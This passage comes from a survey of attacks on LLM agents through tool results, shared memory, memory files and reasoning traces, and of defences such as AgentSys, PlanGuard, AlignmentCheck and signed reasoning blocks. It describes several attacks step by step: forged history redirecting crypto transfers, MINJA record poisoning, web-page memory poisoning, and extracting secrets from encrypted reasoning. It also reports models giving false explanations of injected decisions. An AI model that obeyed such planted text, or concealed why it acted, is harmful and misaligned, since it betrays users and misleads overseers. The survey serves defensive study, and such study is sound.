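| 2 | 15.9% | 0% | | |
| 3 | 40.3% | 35.0% | 0% | |
| 4 | 60.5% | 15.4% | 5.9% | 0% |

Early injections succeeded most often, especially in longer tasks. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the agent rereading the injected text at each step, which gives the attack another chance to work. That probably explains only part of the pattern. The success rate was 15.9% with one call remaining. If every later call carried the same independent risk, the rate would be about 29% with two calls remaining and 40% with three, but the measured rates were 40.3% and 60.5%.

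Longer tasks may be easier to attack. How task length is counted could also matter, because an agent that obeys an injection usually makes an extra call. If the count includes that call, successful attacks move into the rows for longer tasks. This would also explain the zeros, since an agent that makes no call after reading an injection can't have carried it out.

Wen and colleagues' remedy, AgentSys, keeps raw tool results out of the main agent's context. Before each call, the main agent lists the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and returns only those fields, and the harness then discards the worker's context. The worker never receives the user's request. If it tries to use a tool that changes something, a separate model compares the call with the user's request, without access to any tool results. If that model refuses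 the call, another model removes instruction-like text from the result and the worker tries again.

With GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys reduced attack success from 30.7% to 0.8%. Agents using it completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% without it, but used about four times as many tokens. Isolation alone reduced attack success to 2.2%, and the other checks alone reduced it to 8.6%, so most of the protection came from keeping hostile text out of the main context. However, isolation alone also lowered ordinary task completion to 56.1%. A program that repeatedly refined its attacks against the full system succeeded 2.1% of the time overall and 6.9% of the time on banking tasks.

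The remaining weakness is the text in the returned fields. An email address field can hold the attacker's address, and any text field can hold an instruction. The main agent also accepts any valid object in JSON, a standard data format, without strictly checking that the fields match its request. The agent that summarises minutes for Dana needs a field containing a whole summary, which gives the attacker plenty of space to insert instructions.

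### False history shared between users

Hostile text in saved history can reach later sessions and other users. ElizaOS, a platform for cryptocurrency agents, stores conversations in a database and reloads recent messages from all users, so an agent can follow a group's discussions across Discord and X.

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, attacked such an agent in March 2025 with one Discord message. Most of the message imitated the agent's own log, showing an administrator ordering that all transfers go to a certain address, the agent agreeing, and the agent then obeying. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only that question, but the harness saved the entire message.

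About a minute later, a user on X asked the agent to send a small amount of cryptocurrency to another address, and the agent sent it to the attacker's address instead. The transfer was on a test network, so nobody lost money. The agent's public reply showed the attacker's address, so an attentive user could have noticed the change, but only as the transfer went through.

ElizaOS already blocked many simple injections, but the false history worked because neither the harness nor the model checked who had written each line. Although the database stored user identifiers, the model received the history as text, where the invented lines looked like separate messages from other people.

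Patlan and colleagues then built CrAIBench, a benchmark of 166 cryptocurrency tasks, and presented the same malicious text either as a tool result or as retrieved memory. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models tested, the tool-result version almost never worked, while the memory version succeeded 55.1% of the time. The researchers put the false history directly into the context, under a heading that called it past plans and actions retrieved for the current task. The result therefore shows how readily these older models acted on such a record once they received it, not how often an attacker could get one stored and retrieved.

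Three prompt-injection detectors helped only modestly on GPT-4o, and the best still missed about half of the attacks. Patlan and colleagues suggest that the detectors look for commands, whereas the false history describes commands the agent appears to have already accepted. Additional training on similar attacks reduced the attack success rate on Qwen-2.5-14B from 85.1% to 1.7%, though that test used only 121 attacks on single-step tasks.

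### Reasoning that the agent copies from its own records

In the ElizaOS attack, the attacker wrote the false history. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can get the agent itself to write the malicious record, using an attack called MINJA.

The attack targets agents that save each past request q and their reasoning about it, R<sub>q</sub>, as a record (q, R<sub>q</sub>). When a new request arrives, the harness finds the three to five saved requests closest to it in meaning and gives the model their records as worked examples. The model then tends to follow the reasoning in those records.

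Suppose an attacker wants a medical agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds the false claim that A's data is now stored under B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning and looks up B, and the harness saves the result.

A real user's question would not contain the explanation, so the harness might not retrieve this first record for a real user. The attacker therefore asks again several times, removing part of the explanation each time. The agent now sees the attacker's earlier records as examples, so it continues to redirect the question even after the explanation has gone. The final record has the form

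(a<sub>v</sub>, [b<sub>v,t</sub>, R<sub>a<sub>t</sub></sub>]).

Here a<sub>v</sub> is a normal question about the victim v, b<sub>v,t</sub> is the false step that leads from v to the target t, and R<sub>a<sub>t</sub></sub> is the reasoning for the same question about t. When someone later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves this record, copies the false step and looks up patient B.

| Agent and substitution | Model | Records successfully planted | Later requests misdirected |
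|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, one patient for another | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical records, one drug for another | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, one product for another | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, one product for another | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions, a wrong answer | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

On average, the attacker planted records in 98.2% of attempts, and 76.8% of later requests about the victim produced the malicious reasoning. These rates depend on all users sharing one memory. The medical and exam agents also saved every request without anyone checking the result.

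The tests used small memories that began with four records or none, and most tests used 15 attack queries and 50 ordinary requests. In a separate test of the patient substitution, the success rate fell from 68.9% with 25 ordinary requests to 31.1% with 100. The rate stayed above 80% for the drug and shopping substitutions. A hospital agent's memory could be far larger, so the patient results in particular may not hold in real use.

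### One web page, two separate tasks

Many personal agents keep a separate memory for each user, which blocks the usual route for MINJA. In *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested eTAMP (environment-injected trajectory-based agent memory poisoning), an attack on such a memory that requires only the ability to post text on a website.

In one example, a seller hides an instruction in a product page. A user's agent visits the page and completes a purchase normally, and the harness saves everything the agent saw and did. Days later, the user asks the agent to find games on Reddit. The harness retrieves the record of the shopping trip because it seems relevant, and the agent follows the hidden instruction and posts a favourable review of the seller's product. Restricting the agent to the site it needs for each task would not prevent this, because the second task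 requires access to Reddit.

Zou and colleagues tested about 280 pairs of tasks on simulated websites. They used three kinds of hidden text: a plain instruction, a false message about restoring the session, and an instruction to act if the agent was struggling with the site. They tested the third on normal sites and on sites with deliberate faults. The table gives results for four of the six models.

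| Model | Plain instruction | False session message | If struggling, normal site | If struggling, faulty site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.6% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 22.3% | 6.4% | 23.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.8% | 0% | 2.1% | 12.0% |

Attacks on both GPT-5 models succeeded most often on the faulty sites, which ignored 40% of clicks, reversed every scroll and scrambled all typed text. GPT-5-mini was much safer on normal sites, where no attack succeeded more than 4.6% of the time. The false session message still succeeded 22.3% of the time against GPT-5.2 on normal sites.

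Zou and colleagues conclude that frustration makes agents easier to manipulate. However, the hidden text told the agent to act only if it was struggling, so the site faults also met that condition. The researchers also raised the step limit from 15 to 37 on faulty sites, which gave the agent more opportunities to obey. A fairer test would use an unconditional instruction and the same step limit on sites with and without faults.

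In the main tests, the researchers also skipped part of the attack. They added the hostile text to saved trajectories themselves and put those trajectories directly into the context, without a retrieval system. In separate runs of the whole first task with four models, not including GPT-5.2, the agent saw the hostile page 59% to 78% of the time. When it did, the later attack succeeded about as often as in the main tests.

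The saved web pages reached the model as user messages, as all of this agent's observations do. Results might differ in a harness that uses tool tags. Zou and colleagues also tested only complete trajectories. A memory that stores summaries might omit the hostile instruction or restate it in the agent's own words.

### Memory files in real products

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex often keep their memory in plain text files. Some hold notes the agent writes for itself, and others hold project instructions. Researchers have shown several ways to abuse these files.

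Researchers at Cisco used a malicious software package to overwrite Claude Code's MEMORY.md files. The user asked the agent to set up a project and agreed to let it install the project's packages. Installing them ran the attacker's code, which changed the memory for every project and added a program that inserted text before each prompt. When the researchers asked where to store a secret access key, the agent recommended putting it in the project's source code and gave no security warning.

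The tested version of Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt. Anthropic removed them from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which gives the files less authority but does not establish who wrote them. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account, including any scripts that run under it, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

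That position is partly reasonable, because code with this much access could steal the key directly. But a poisoned memory can remain after the user removes the package. A Cisco researcher warns in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that one poisoned memory can also spread to other users and subagents. Cisco's published demonstration shows only that a poisoned memory persists across projects and sessions on one machine.

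An attacker who cannot run code on the user's machine must get the agent to change its own memory. Two studies from July 2026 give different impressions of how hard this is. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) found that untrusted content rarely made Claude Code or Codex overwrite their instruction and behaviour files. Hostile text already in those files could influence current and later sessions, though results varied widely between models and attacks.

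Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, planted false memories in AI agents with a single email. Their attack, MemGhost, succeeded if the agent saved the false memory, did not reveal this to the user, and behaved differently in a later session as a result. It succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw, a personal agent, with GPT-5.4. The rate was 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software kit and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

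The attackers' effort probably explains much of the difference. Gadgil and colleagues tried to get hostile text into memory only in an initial exploration, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write effective emails by testing them on a copy of a typical agent. The targets also differed. A personal agent is supposed to remember facts and preferences from email, but a coding agent has little reason to rewrite a project's rules because of text on a web page.

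Even when hostile text reaches a memory file, it may have little effect on the agent's work. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) planted project files that discouraged safety checks in code. They tested two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with two other models. The share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. In 30 of 204 comparisons, only one version of the code was secure, and in 15 of those it was the version written with the malicious file.

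Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages to the developer, but OpenCode rarely mentioned it outside its reasoning. In 18 sessions, the agent called the file an attack in its reasoning. Three of those sessions produced less secure code than the runs without the file, and two produced more secure code, so noticing the attack did not reliably protect the code.

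### Attempts outside the laboratory

Microsoft (2026) found real attempts to plant memories in AI assistants. Over 60 days, its researchers identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies, mostly hidden behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

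The senders were legitimate businesses trying to promote themselves by influencing assistants' memories. Microsoft did not measure how many assistants saved the instructions, and notes that the effect varied between products and over time.

Gadgil and colleagues cite a more clearly malicious campaign documented by the security company Snyk. Attackers published harmful add-ons on ClawHub, a registry of skills for agents, and used them to poison the SOUL.md and MEMORY.md files that shape an agent's behaviour. This campaign and the known product demonstrations involve notes, preferences and standing instructions, and do not show attackers changing saved plans or task lists.

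### What better memory management would stop

The cases differ in who can write a record, who later reads it, and what the record shows about its origin.

| Case | Who could write it | Whose agent later read it | Apparent origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result in the context | Anyone whose text a tool returned | The same user's, later in the task | A tool, unless the agent restated it |
| ElizaOS | Any user of the shared agent | Another user's | Earlier messages from several speakers |
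| MINJA | Any user of the shared agent | Another user's | The agent's own past reasoning |
| eTAMP | Anyone able to post on a website | The same user's, on another site | A saved page with its web address |
| Cisco's Claude Code attack | Code running under the user's account | The same user's, in every project | The user's or agent's notes |
| MemGhost | Anyone able to email the user | The same user's, in a later session | The agent's saved memory |
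| Promotional links | A website whose link the user clicked | The same user's, in a later conversation | The user's preferences |

Separate memory for each user would have stopped the ElizaOS attack from reaching other people, and would stop MINJA unless the attacker took over the victim's account. It would not stop the last four attacks, because they put false information into the victim's own memory. It would also make ElizaOS less useful, because its users want an agent that remembers the group's discussions.

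Expiry limits how long a false record can cause harm. In the eTAMP example, days pass between the two tasks, so a short enough expiry time could have prevented the attack. Expiry would not have stopped the ElizaOS demonstration, which took about a minute, and it would not stop a MINJA attacker who plants records shortly before the victim uses the agent. Short expiry times also delete useful preferences, so a harness could keep preferences that the user has confirmed and delete unconfirmed records sooner.

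Recording the source of each entry would help in more of these cases, but only if the harness stores the source outside the text that an attacker can write. For ElizaOS, the harness could label the whole Discord message with its real sender, so that words attributed to an invented administrator would still be recorded as coming from the attacker's account. For MINJA, it could record whose request produced each piece of reasoning and avoid using one patient's or customer's record to answer another person's request.

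A source label does not protect the user if the model can ignore it. In the eTAMP tests, the saved pages included their web addresses, and agents still followed the hidden instructions. The harness therefore has to restrict the actions that a record from an untrusted source can trigger. It must also keep the label attached when the agent summarises or rewrites the record, or a false claim from an email will later look like something the agent established itself.

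For some actions, the agent doesn't need to trust its memory. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d'Oleire Uquillas advises developers not to let memory alone determine a payment. In the ElizaOS case, the user's request included the correct address. A transfer tool that compared the destination with that request could have blocked the payment, even while the false history was still in the context.

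## Checking thoughts and plans before the agent acts

A payment tool can compare the destination with the user's request without evaluating the agent's reasoning. Few actions are that easy to check, so researchers have also tried to catch attacks earlier, in the thought or plan that leads to the action. Using the model itself as the checker would add the least overhead, if it could detect tampering with its own reasoning.

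### Whether a model notices the change

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The researchers placed a chain of thought in the model's reasoning slot, warned the model that someone might have modified it, and asked whether anyone had. Half of the chains were unaltered, so guessing would score 50%. The questions came from a graduate-level science test, a broader academic test and a mathematics competition.

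The researchers edited the reasoning in six ways. They inserted an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest, deleted one step, deleted the second half of the chain, paraphrased one step, paraphrased the whole text, or replaced it with another model's reasoning on the same problem.

When given finished reasoning, the models did only slightly better than guessing, and the difference was often not statistically significant. On the science and broader academic tests, most results were no better than chance even when half of the reasoning was missing. In a second condition, the model received the first half of the reasoning and was told to continue it and point out any changes as it went. Accuracy was usually similar or worse.

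The third condition used reasoning that another model had written. If models had special access to their own reasoning, they should have detected changes to their own chains better than changes to another model's. On the broader academic test, none of the four models did significantly better with its own chains.

These accuracy figures don't separate false alarms from missed edits. On an even mix of edited and untouched chains, a model scores 60% if it catches 20% of the edits and raises no false alarms, or if it catches 90% and wrongly flags 70% of the untouched chains. These two models would behave very differently in a real agent, where nearly all of the reasoning is unaltered. In early tests without the warning, the models flagged nothing.

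Napa and colleagues also told the models what kind of edit had been made and asked them to find it. On the broader academic test, the models located the rainforest sentence in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few per cent. The rainforest sentence is very easy to spot. When the researchers replaced it with one that fitted the subject but didn't follow from the previous step, every model's accuracy at detecting a change fell below 50%.

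The successful detections relied on flaws that any careful reader could find. Kimi K2.5 noticed that an analysis of answer options skipped from G to I, and Qwen3 noticed that the option labels no longer matched the question. An attacker can avoid such flaws by writing a coherent step.

Two things limit what this implies for attacks. First, most of the edits were harmless, and Napa and colleagues cite informal tests by other researchers in which models more often detected edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. Second, Napa and colleagues couldn't test the leading closed models, because the providers don't let outsiders write in the reasoning slot. Ye and colleagues report that these models now reject some forged thoughts because they don't resemble their own.

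### Asking the model to explain itself

A developer who suspects tampering might ask the agent why it did something. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how informative the answer would be. They asked three open models for lists that nearly always included a particular member, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a thought telling the model to leave that member out. An "extreme" thought gave hatred of humans as the reason, and a "plausible" one gave a milder reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Finally, they asked the model why the name was missing.

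| Model | Expected name listed, no inserted thought | With extreme thought | With plausible thought | Model admits extreme reason | Model admits plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted thoughts changed most answers, which is strong evidence that these models use the text in their reasoning slot. The models often made up reasons for the omission, such as wanting scientists from a wider range of fields.

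The admission rates probably understate the models' honesty. Hao and colleagues describe asking the follow-up question for all 30,000 answers produced with an inserted thought, including those that still contained the expected name and so left nothing to admit. If every admission by DeepSeek-R1 came from an answer that did omit the name, it admitted the plausible reason in about 63% of such answers (35.3 out of 56.4). The same correction raises its figure for the extreme reason only to about 7%, so it still usually concealed the embarrassing reason.

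In the published case studies, the experimenters had also encouraged secrecy. They told DeepSeek-R1 in a system prompt that its thinking was private and that users could not see it without permission, and they worded the inserted thought to present the omission as the model's own decision. In one transcript, the model then reasoned that the user must never know. Given this set-up, the transcript is weak evidence of a general tendency to deceive.

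One of these case studies placed the same hostile instruction in different parts of the context. When it was in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 treated it as the user's wish and said so when asked. When it was in the reasoning slot, the model adopted it as its own decision and gave a false explanation. This is only one example, but it suggests that questioning the agent is least useful when the attacker has inserted text into its reasoning. The recorded reasoning was more informative than the model's answer because it still contained the inserted text.

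### The user correction that never happened

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, found a more extreme kind of false explanation, but with a very different method. The injection changed the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) and left the text unchanged.

Ou recorded a model's activations as it prepared to write a haiku about one topic, such as quarks, and removed the part common to other prompts. Ou then added the rest to the same model's activations while it read a request for a haiku about a cellphone. The prompt did not contain the word "quark". When asked to repeat the request, six open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters named the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. For the four models whose haikus could be scored, 99% of the poems were about the injected topic.

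Warnings in the prompt barely helped. Ou tried a vague remark that something was off, an instruction to reread the request, and a statement of the true topic. With each warning, the model dropped the injected topic and wrote only about the true one in 3% or 4% of cases.

Many models instead invented an explanation for the conflict. One model, asked for a haiku about a quark when the injected topic was antibiotics, reasoned that the user had first asked for quarks and then corrected themselves. In R1-Qwen-7B, the only model examined for this, such stories about the user appeared in 8% of the chains of thought after the vague warning, 33% after the instruction to reread, and 46% after the warning that named the true topic. Each figure comes from only 24 chains, and deciding what counts as an invented story takes some judgement (a human coder agreed with the automated one on 21 of 24).

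Ou's control experiment suggests that the result doesn't carry over to the other attacks in this field, which work through text. When an ordinary written request for the wrong topic replaced the injection, the same model followed the warning that named the true topic in 6 of 8 cases. Someone who posts a web page or edits a memory file can't alter activations, because that requires access to the running model. An insider or an intruder in the provider's systems might have that access.

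The experiment is still useful for deciding where to put a check. Self-checks failed because the model relied on the same corrupted idea of what the user wanted. The user's words stayed intact in the prompt, so an outside program that kept a copy of them could have compared "cellphone" with a poem about quarks.

### PlanGuard, step by step

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, put such a comparison between the agent and its tools. Before the agent starts, a separate planner receives only the user's instruction I and the descriptions of the available tools T. It never sees web pages, emails or other retrieved text. It produces a reference set of expected tool calls,

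S<sub>ref</sub> = P(I, T) = {a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, …, a<sub>k</sub>},

where P is the planner and each a is a tool with its parameters. The agent then works as usual, but PlanGuard intercepts each call and compares it with the set. For the agent that summarises minutes and emails them to Dana, the comparison might go as follows.

| Proposed call | What PlanGuard does | Example |
|---|---|---|
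| Same tool and parameters as an expected call | Allows it | Open the minutes |
| Tool absent from the reference set | Blocks it | Delete a file |
| Expected tool, different parameters | Sends it to a second check | Email Dana a summary that the planner could not have written in advance |

The second check is a language model that decides whether the difference is harmless, given the instruction, the reference set, the proposed call and the thought r that the agent wrote before the call. The simplest harmless difference is in format, such as "last_week" in the plan and "lastweek" in the call.

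Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on the 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as agent, planner and checker. They told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool result, so that its safety training would not hide weaknesses in the defence. Attacks then succeeded 72.8% of the time without PlanGuard and 0% with it. The false alarm rate is 1.49% in the abstract, but the results section lists 0.97% for direct-harm cases and 3.28% for data-theft cases. Without the second check, these rates rose to 27% and 38% respectively.

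The first comparison achieved the zero alone, which makes the result less impressive than it looks. InjecAgent has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals, so an attack normally needs a tool that the reference set lacks, and PlanGuard automatically blocks calls to such tools. Checking every call separately is a real strength, because Wang's comparison of whole plans could miss one hostile step among ten harmless ones. However, the benchmark provides little evidence about attacks that use an expected tool with a changed parameter, which the second check has to catch. For example, an attacker who wants the minutes would add an address to the email.

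The design has other gaps that the test could not show. The set of expected actions doesn't record their order or number, so if one payment of $50 is expected, the rules as published would also allow a second identical payment. Open-ended tasks, such as working through a user's to-do list, are also a problem because the planner can't know which tools they will require, and PlanGuard blocks an unexpected tool without review. InjecAgent's tasks are simple enough that this rarely happens, so the false alarm rate could be much higher on other tasks.

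### The case against adaptive attacks

Gong and Deng argue that even an attacker who knows exactly how PlanGuard works would struggle to defeat it in practice, but they did not test this with such an attack.

The planner runs first and never reads retrieved text, so the attacker cannot influence it as long as the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The planner does read those descriptions, and an outside developer may have written them. Keeping retrieved text from the planner protects only the reference set, which leaves the second check as the attacker's remaining target.

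Gong and Deng reason that to mislead that check, an attacker would have to make the agent copy a persuasive message into a tool parameter. They expect the agent to struggle with this and the tool's format rules to reject the result. Dates and account numbers do leave little room for a message, but agents often copy outside text into emails, search queries and files, which have plenty of room for one. The summary for Dana is made from the minutes, so whoever wrote the minutes already influences that parameter.

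The second check also reads the agent's thought, which is a more serious problem. The agent writes the thought after reading the untrusted content, and no format rule applies to it. Suppose the minutes contain a false notice that Dana has a new address. The agent treats the notice as true, writes in its thought that the address has changed, and proposes an email to the new one. The proposed call uses the expected tool with a different parameter, and the check receives a sensible explanation in the agent's own words. It is unknown whether the check would accept that explanation, but the attacker has not had to put anything into a structured field. Gong and Deng themselves criticise an earlier defence because hostile text in the context can manipulate a model's reasoning.

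Leaving the thought out of the second check would close this route. It might also bring back some false alarms, because the thought can explain a harmless difference.

Gong and Deng acknowledge that if the user writes "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can predict a payment but not the amount or the recipient. Both must come from the untrusted email, and the reference set contains nothing to compare them with. Requests like this make up a large part of what people want agents to do. Choi and colleagues' forged data would be hard to catch for the same reason, since it supplies false values for actions the user requested.

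### Watching the reasoning as it develops

Meta's AlignmentCheck does not use a reference plan. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as one of three parts of a security system for agents. A second language model reads the agent's thoughts and actions as they accumulate and compares them with the user's stated goal. According to Meta's documentation, AlignmentCheck considers the whole record of the task, so it can detect a gradual drift that no single step would reveal.

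Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes an AI travel agent planning a beach holiday. Hidden text on a review site tells the agent to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside server. AlignmentCheck should stop the agent when it turns from the holiday to the chat history, before it prepares the request that would leak the data. PlanGuard would intervene only when the agent proposed a call.

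This check also suits tasks that can't be planned in advance. If a flight search shows that the user's dates are full, the agent can look at other dates, and the checker only has to decide whether doing so still helps book the user's holiday. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a similar check that OpenAI offers developers. It tests whether each tool call matches the user's goal before the call runs.

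*Cybersecurity for Agents*, a DeepLearning.AI summary of the work, reports that AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks in a private Meta dataset, with a false alarm rate of 2.5%. LlamaFirewall, which includes AlignmentCheck and a filter for hostile text, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%, but this result does not show how much AlignmentCheck contributed. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own products, but Chennabasappa and colleagues called AlignmentCheck "still experimental" when they released it.

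AlignmentCheck's false alarm rate is well below the 16% of Nakash and colleagues' safe reflector, though the datasets differ. But AlignmentCheck depends even more heavily on the agent's reasoning than PlanGuard does. An attack can lead the agent to write a plausible link between the user's goal and the attacker's, as Patlan and colleagues' chained injections do. That link also gives the checker a reason to let the agent continue.

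### False alarms over a working week

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions in a week and a checker wrongly flags 1% of them. On average, the user faces

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

interruptions, or two each working day, with no attack at all. At AlignmentCheck's 2.5% there would be 25, and at PlanGuard's 1.49% about 15, if those rates apply to each action.

False alarms disrupt long tasks most. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a harmless task of 20 actions has an 18% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>). An interrupted task fails if the checker stops the agent instead of asking the user.

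If the week also includes one real attack and the checker catches 83% of attacks, the user can expect 10 false alarms and 0.83 true ones, so about 92% of the alarms would be false. At that ratio, users may well stop reading the alerts carefully, as Nakash and colleagues warned.

A developer can reduce the number of false alarms by checking fewer actions. If only 50 of the 1,000 weekly actions send something out, spend money or delete data, checking only those at a 1% false-alarm rate produces one false alarm every two weeks. But an attack can corrupt the agent's notes during the unchecked steps, and the checker will see only the action that eventually follows.

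### What survives an attacker who adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second* by tailoring attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. PlanGuard's 0% comes from tests with fixed attacks, so there is reason to doubt it too, at least for the part that relies on a model's judgement.

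Checking actions against the user's task can still help. The best evidence comes from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their method, RETA, trains the agent itself to reason after each tool result about whether its next action follows from the user's request. They argue that an attacker can reword an injection endlessly but cannot change the request. During training, they gave a simulated attacker extra reward for finding new strategies, so that the agent would not learn to recognise only a few.

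He and colleagues then tested six kinds of attack in which the attacker could observe the defended agent and revise the injection. None succeeded more than 10% of the time. With 40 test cases per attack, the average success rates on the two models were 2.92% (7 of 240 attempts) and 3.75% (9 of 240). The result is more impressive because the cases were already known to be vulnerable. However, both models were small (4 and 8 billion parameters), and an attacker with more time or direct access to the model might do better. A 3% failure rate is also too high for an agent with access to a bank account if the attacker can keep trying.

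With RETA, the model that reads the hostile text also does the checking, so RETA can't replace an outside check. It can still reduce how often the agent proposes a bad action. An outside checker such as AlignmentCheck can catch some of the remaining bad actions, and developers can use its alarms to find the web page or memory entry that misled the agent.

The most dependable part of these systems is PlanGuard's rule that blocks any tool that is not in the reference set. An attacker's reason for deleting a file, however convincing, does not affect the result of this check.

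## Signing and encrypting the reasoning record

Ordinary cryptography is enough to check whether a thought has changed since the model wrote it. Judging whether the thought makes sense usually takes another model, which an attacker may also fool. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have some version of the cryptographic check, because their models' reasoning leaves their servers between calls and the harness has to send it back.

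Some customers don't allow providers to retain data, so the providers can't store the reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) describes what OpenAI does for these customers. It encrypts the reasoning and gives it to the customer's harness. When the harness sends it back, the server decrypts it in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it. OpenAI reports that returning the reasoning after tool calls improved results on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, by about 3%. Encryption also keeps competitors from reading the reasoning and training their own models on it.

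### A thinking block's round trip

Anthropic's *Thinking* explains how this works for Claude. For the agent that emails a summary to Dana, the first two calls would go as follows.

1. The harness sends the user's request, and Claude reasons that it needs the minutes first.
2. The API, the interface through which the harness reaches the model, returns a thinking block and a call to the file tool. The block has a readable field, which holds a summary of the reasoning or nothing, and a signature field, which holds the full reasoning in encrypted form.
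3. The harness runs the file tool and sends back the request, the untouched thinking block, the tool call and the minutes.
4. The server checks the signature, decrypts the reasoning and puts it back into Claude's context. If the signature doesn't verify, the API rejects the request.

If the API returned the readable field empty, the server ignores any text that someone later adds there. A false thought in that field could mislead a person reading the logs, but it would not reach the model.

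*Extended thinking with tool use* (Albert, 2025), a tutorial that now runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5, demonstrates the signature check. A user asks whether to leave extra time to cycle across Berlin, and Claude calls a weather tool. The API accepted the next request when the conversation history was unchanged. It rejected the request when the tutorial's code changed the last four characters of the thinking block's signature, and also when the block was intact but the word "Thanks!" had been added to the user's original question.

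### An illustration with a message authentication code

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short code computed from a message and a secret key. Let K be the provider's key, r the model's thought, and c everything the model had received before it: the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the earlier messages. The server could compute

t = MAC<sub>K</sub>(c, r)

and send t along with the thought. When the harness returns a context c′ and a thought r′, the server computes MAC<sub>K</sub>(c′, r′) and accepts the thought only if the result equals t. A change to a single word in either part gives a different code. An attacker without K can only guess, and a guess at a 128-bit code has one chance in 2<sup>128</sup> of being right.

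If the server computed MAC<sub>K</sub>(r) instead, it would still detect an edited thought, but not a genuine one that someone had moved into a different conversation.

This illustrates the principle and doesn't describe any provider's system. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider had documented its cryptography in detail as of July 2026. The best outside evidence is in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), where the cryptographer Matthew Green describes a weekend of tests. Green found no true digital signature, which anyone with the public key could check, in Anthropic's signature field. The field looked more like authenticated encryption, which uses a secret key to hide a message and detect changes to it. If that's right, only Anthropic can verify a block, and a developer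 who suspects that someone has altered a stored block has to submit it to the API to find out.

### Genuine thoughts in the wrong conversation

In those tests, from May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rejected altered blocks but accepted unaltered ones that were out of order or came from another session or account. Green had GPT-5.5 reason about a social security number, then inserted the encrypted block into a new session under a different account. The model produced the same number without being asked for it.

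Panfilov and colleagues turned this into working attacks on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They passed a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company and got the weaker one to copy it out in plain text. They recovered 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information from 315,320 encrypted blocks in public code repositories, which the developers who published them couldn't read.

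The same paper describes hiding prompt injections in encrypted blocks and planting them in publicly shared agent logs. Such a block passes an integrity check because the provider's own server sealed it, and it appears only as random-looking characters to a filter in the victim's harness. The attacker no longer has to imitate the model's reasoning on a web page, since the injected text arrives in the real reasoning slot. The attacker still has to get the block into the victim's history, for example by persuading someone to continue a shared log.

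### Tying a thought to its conversation

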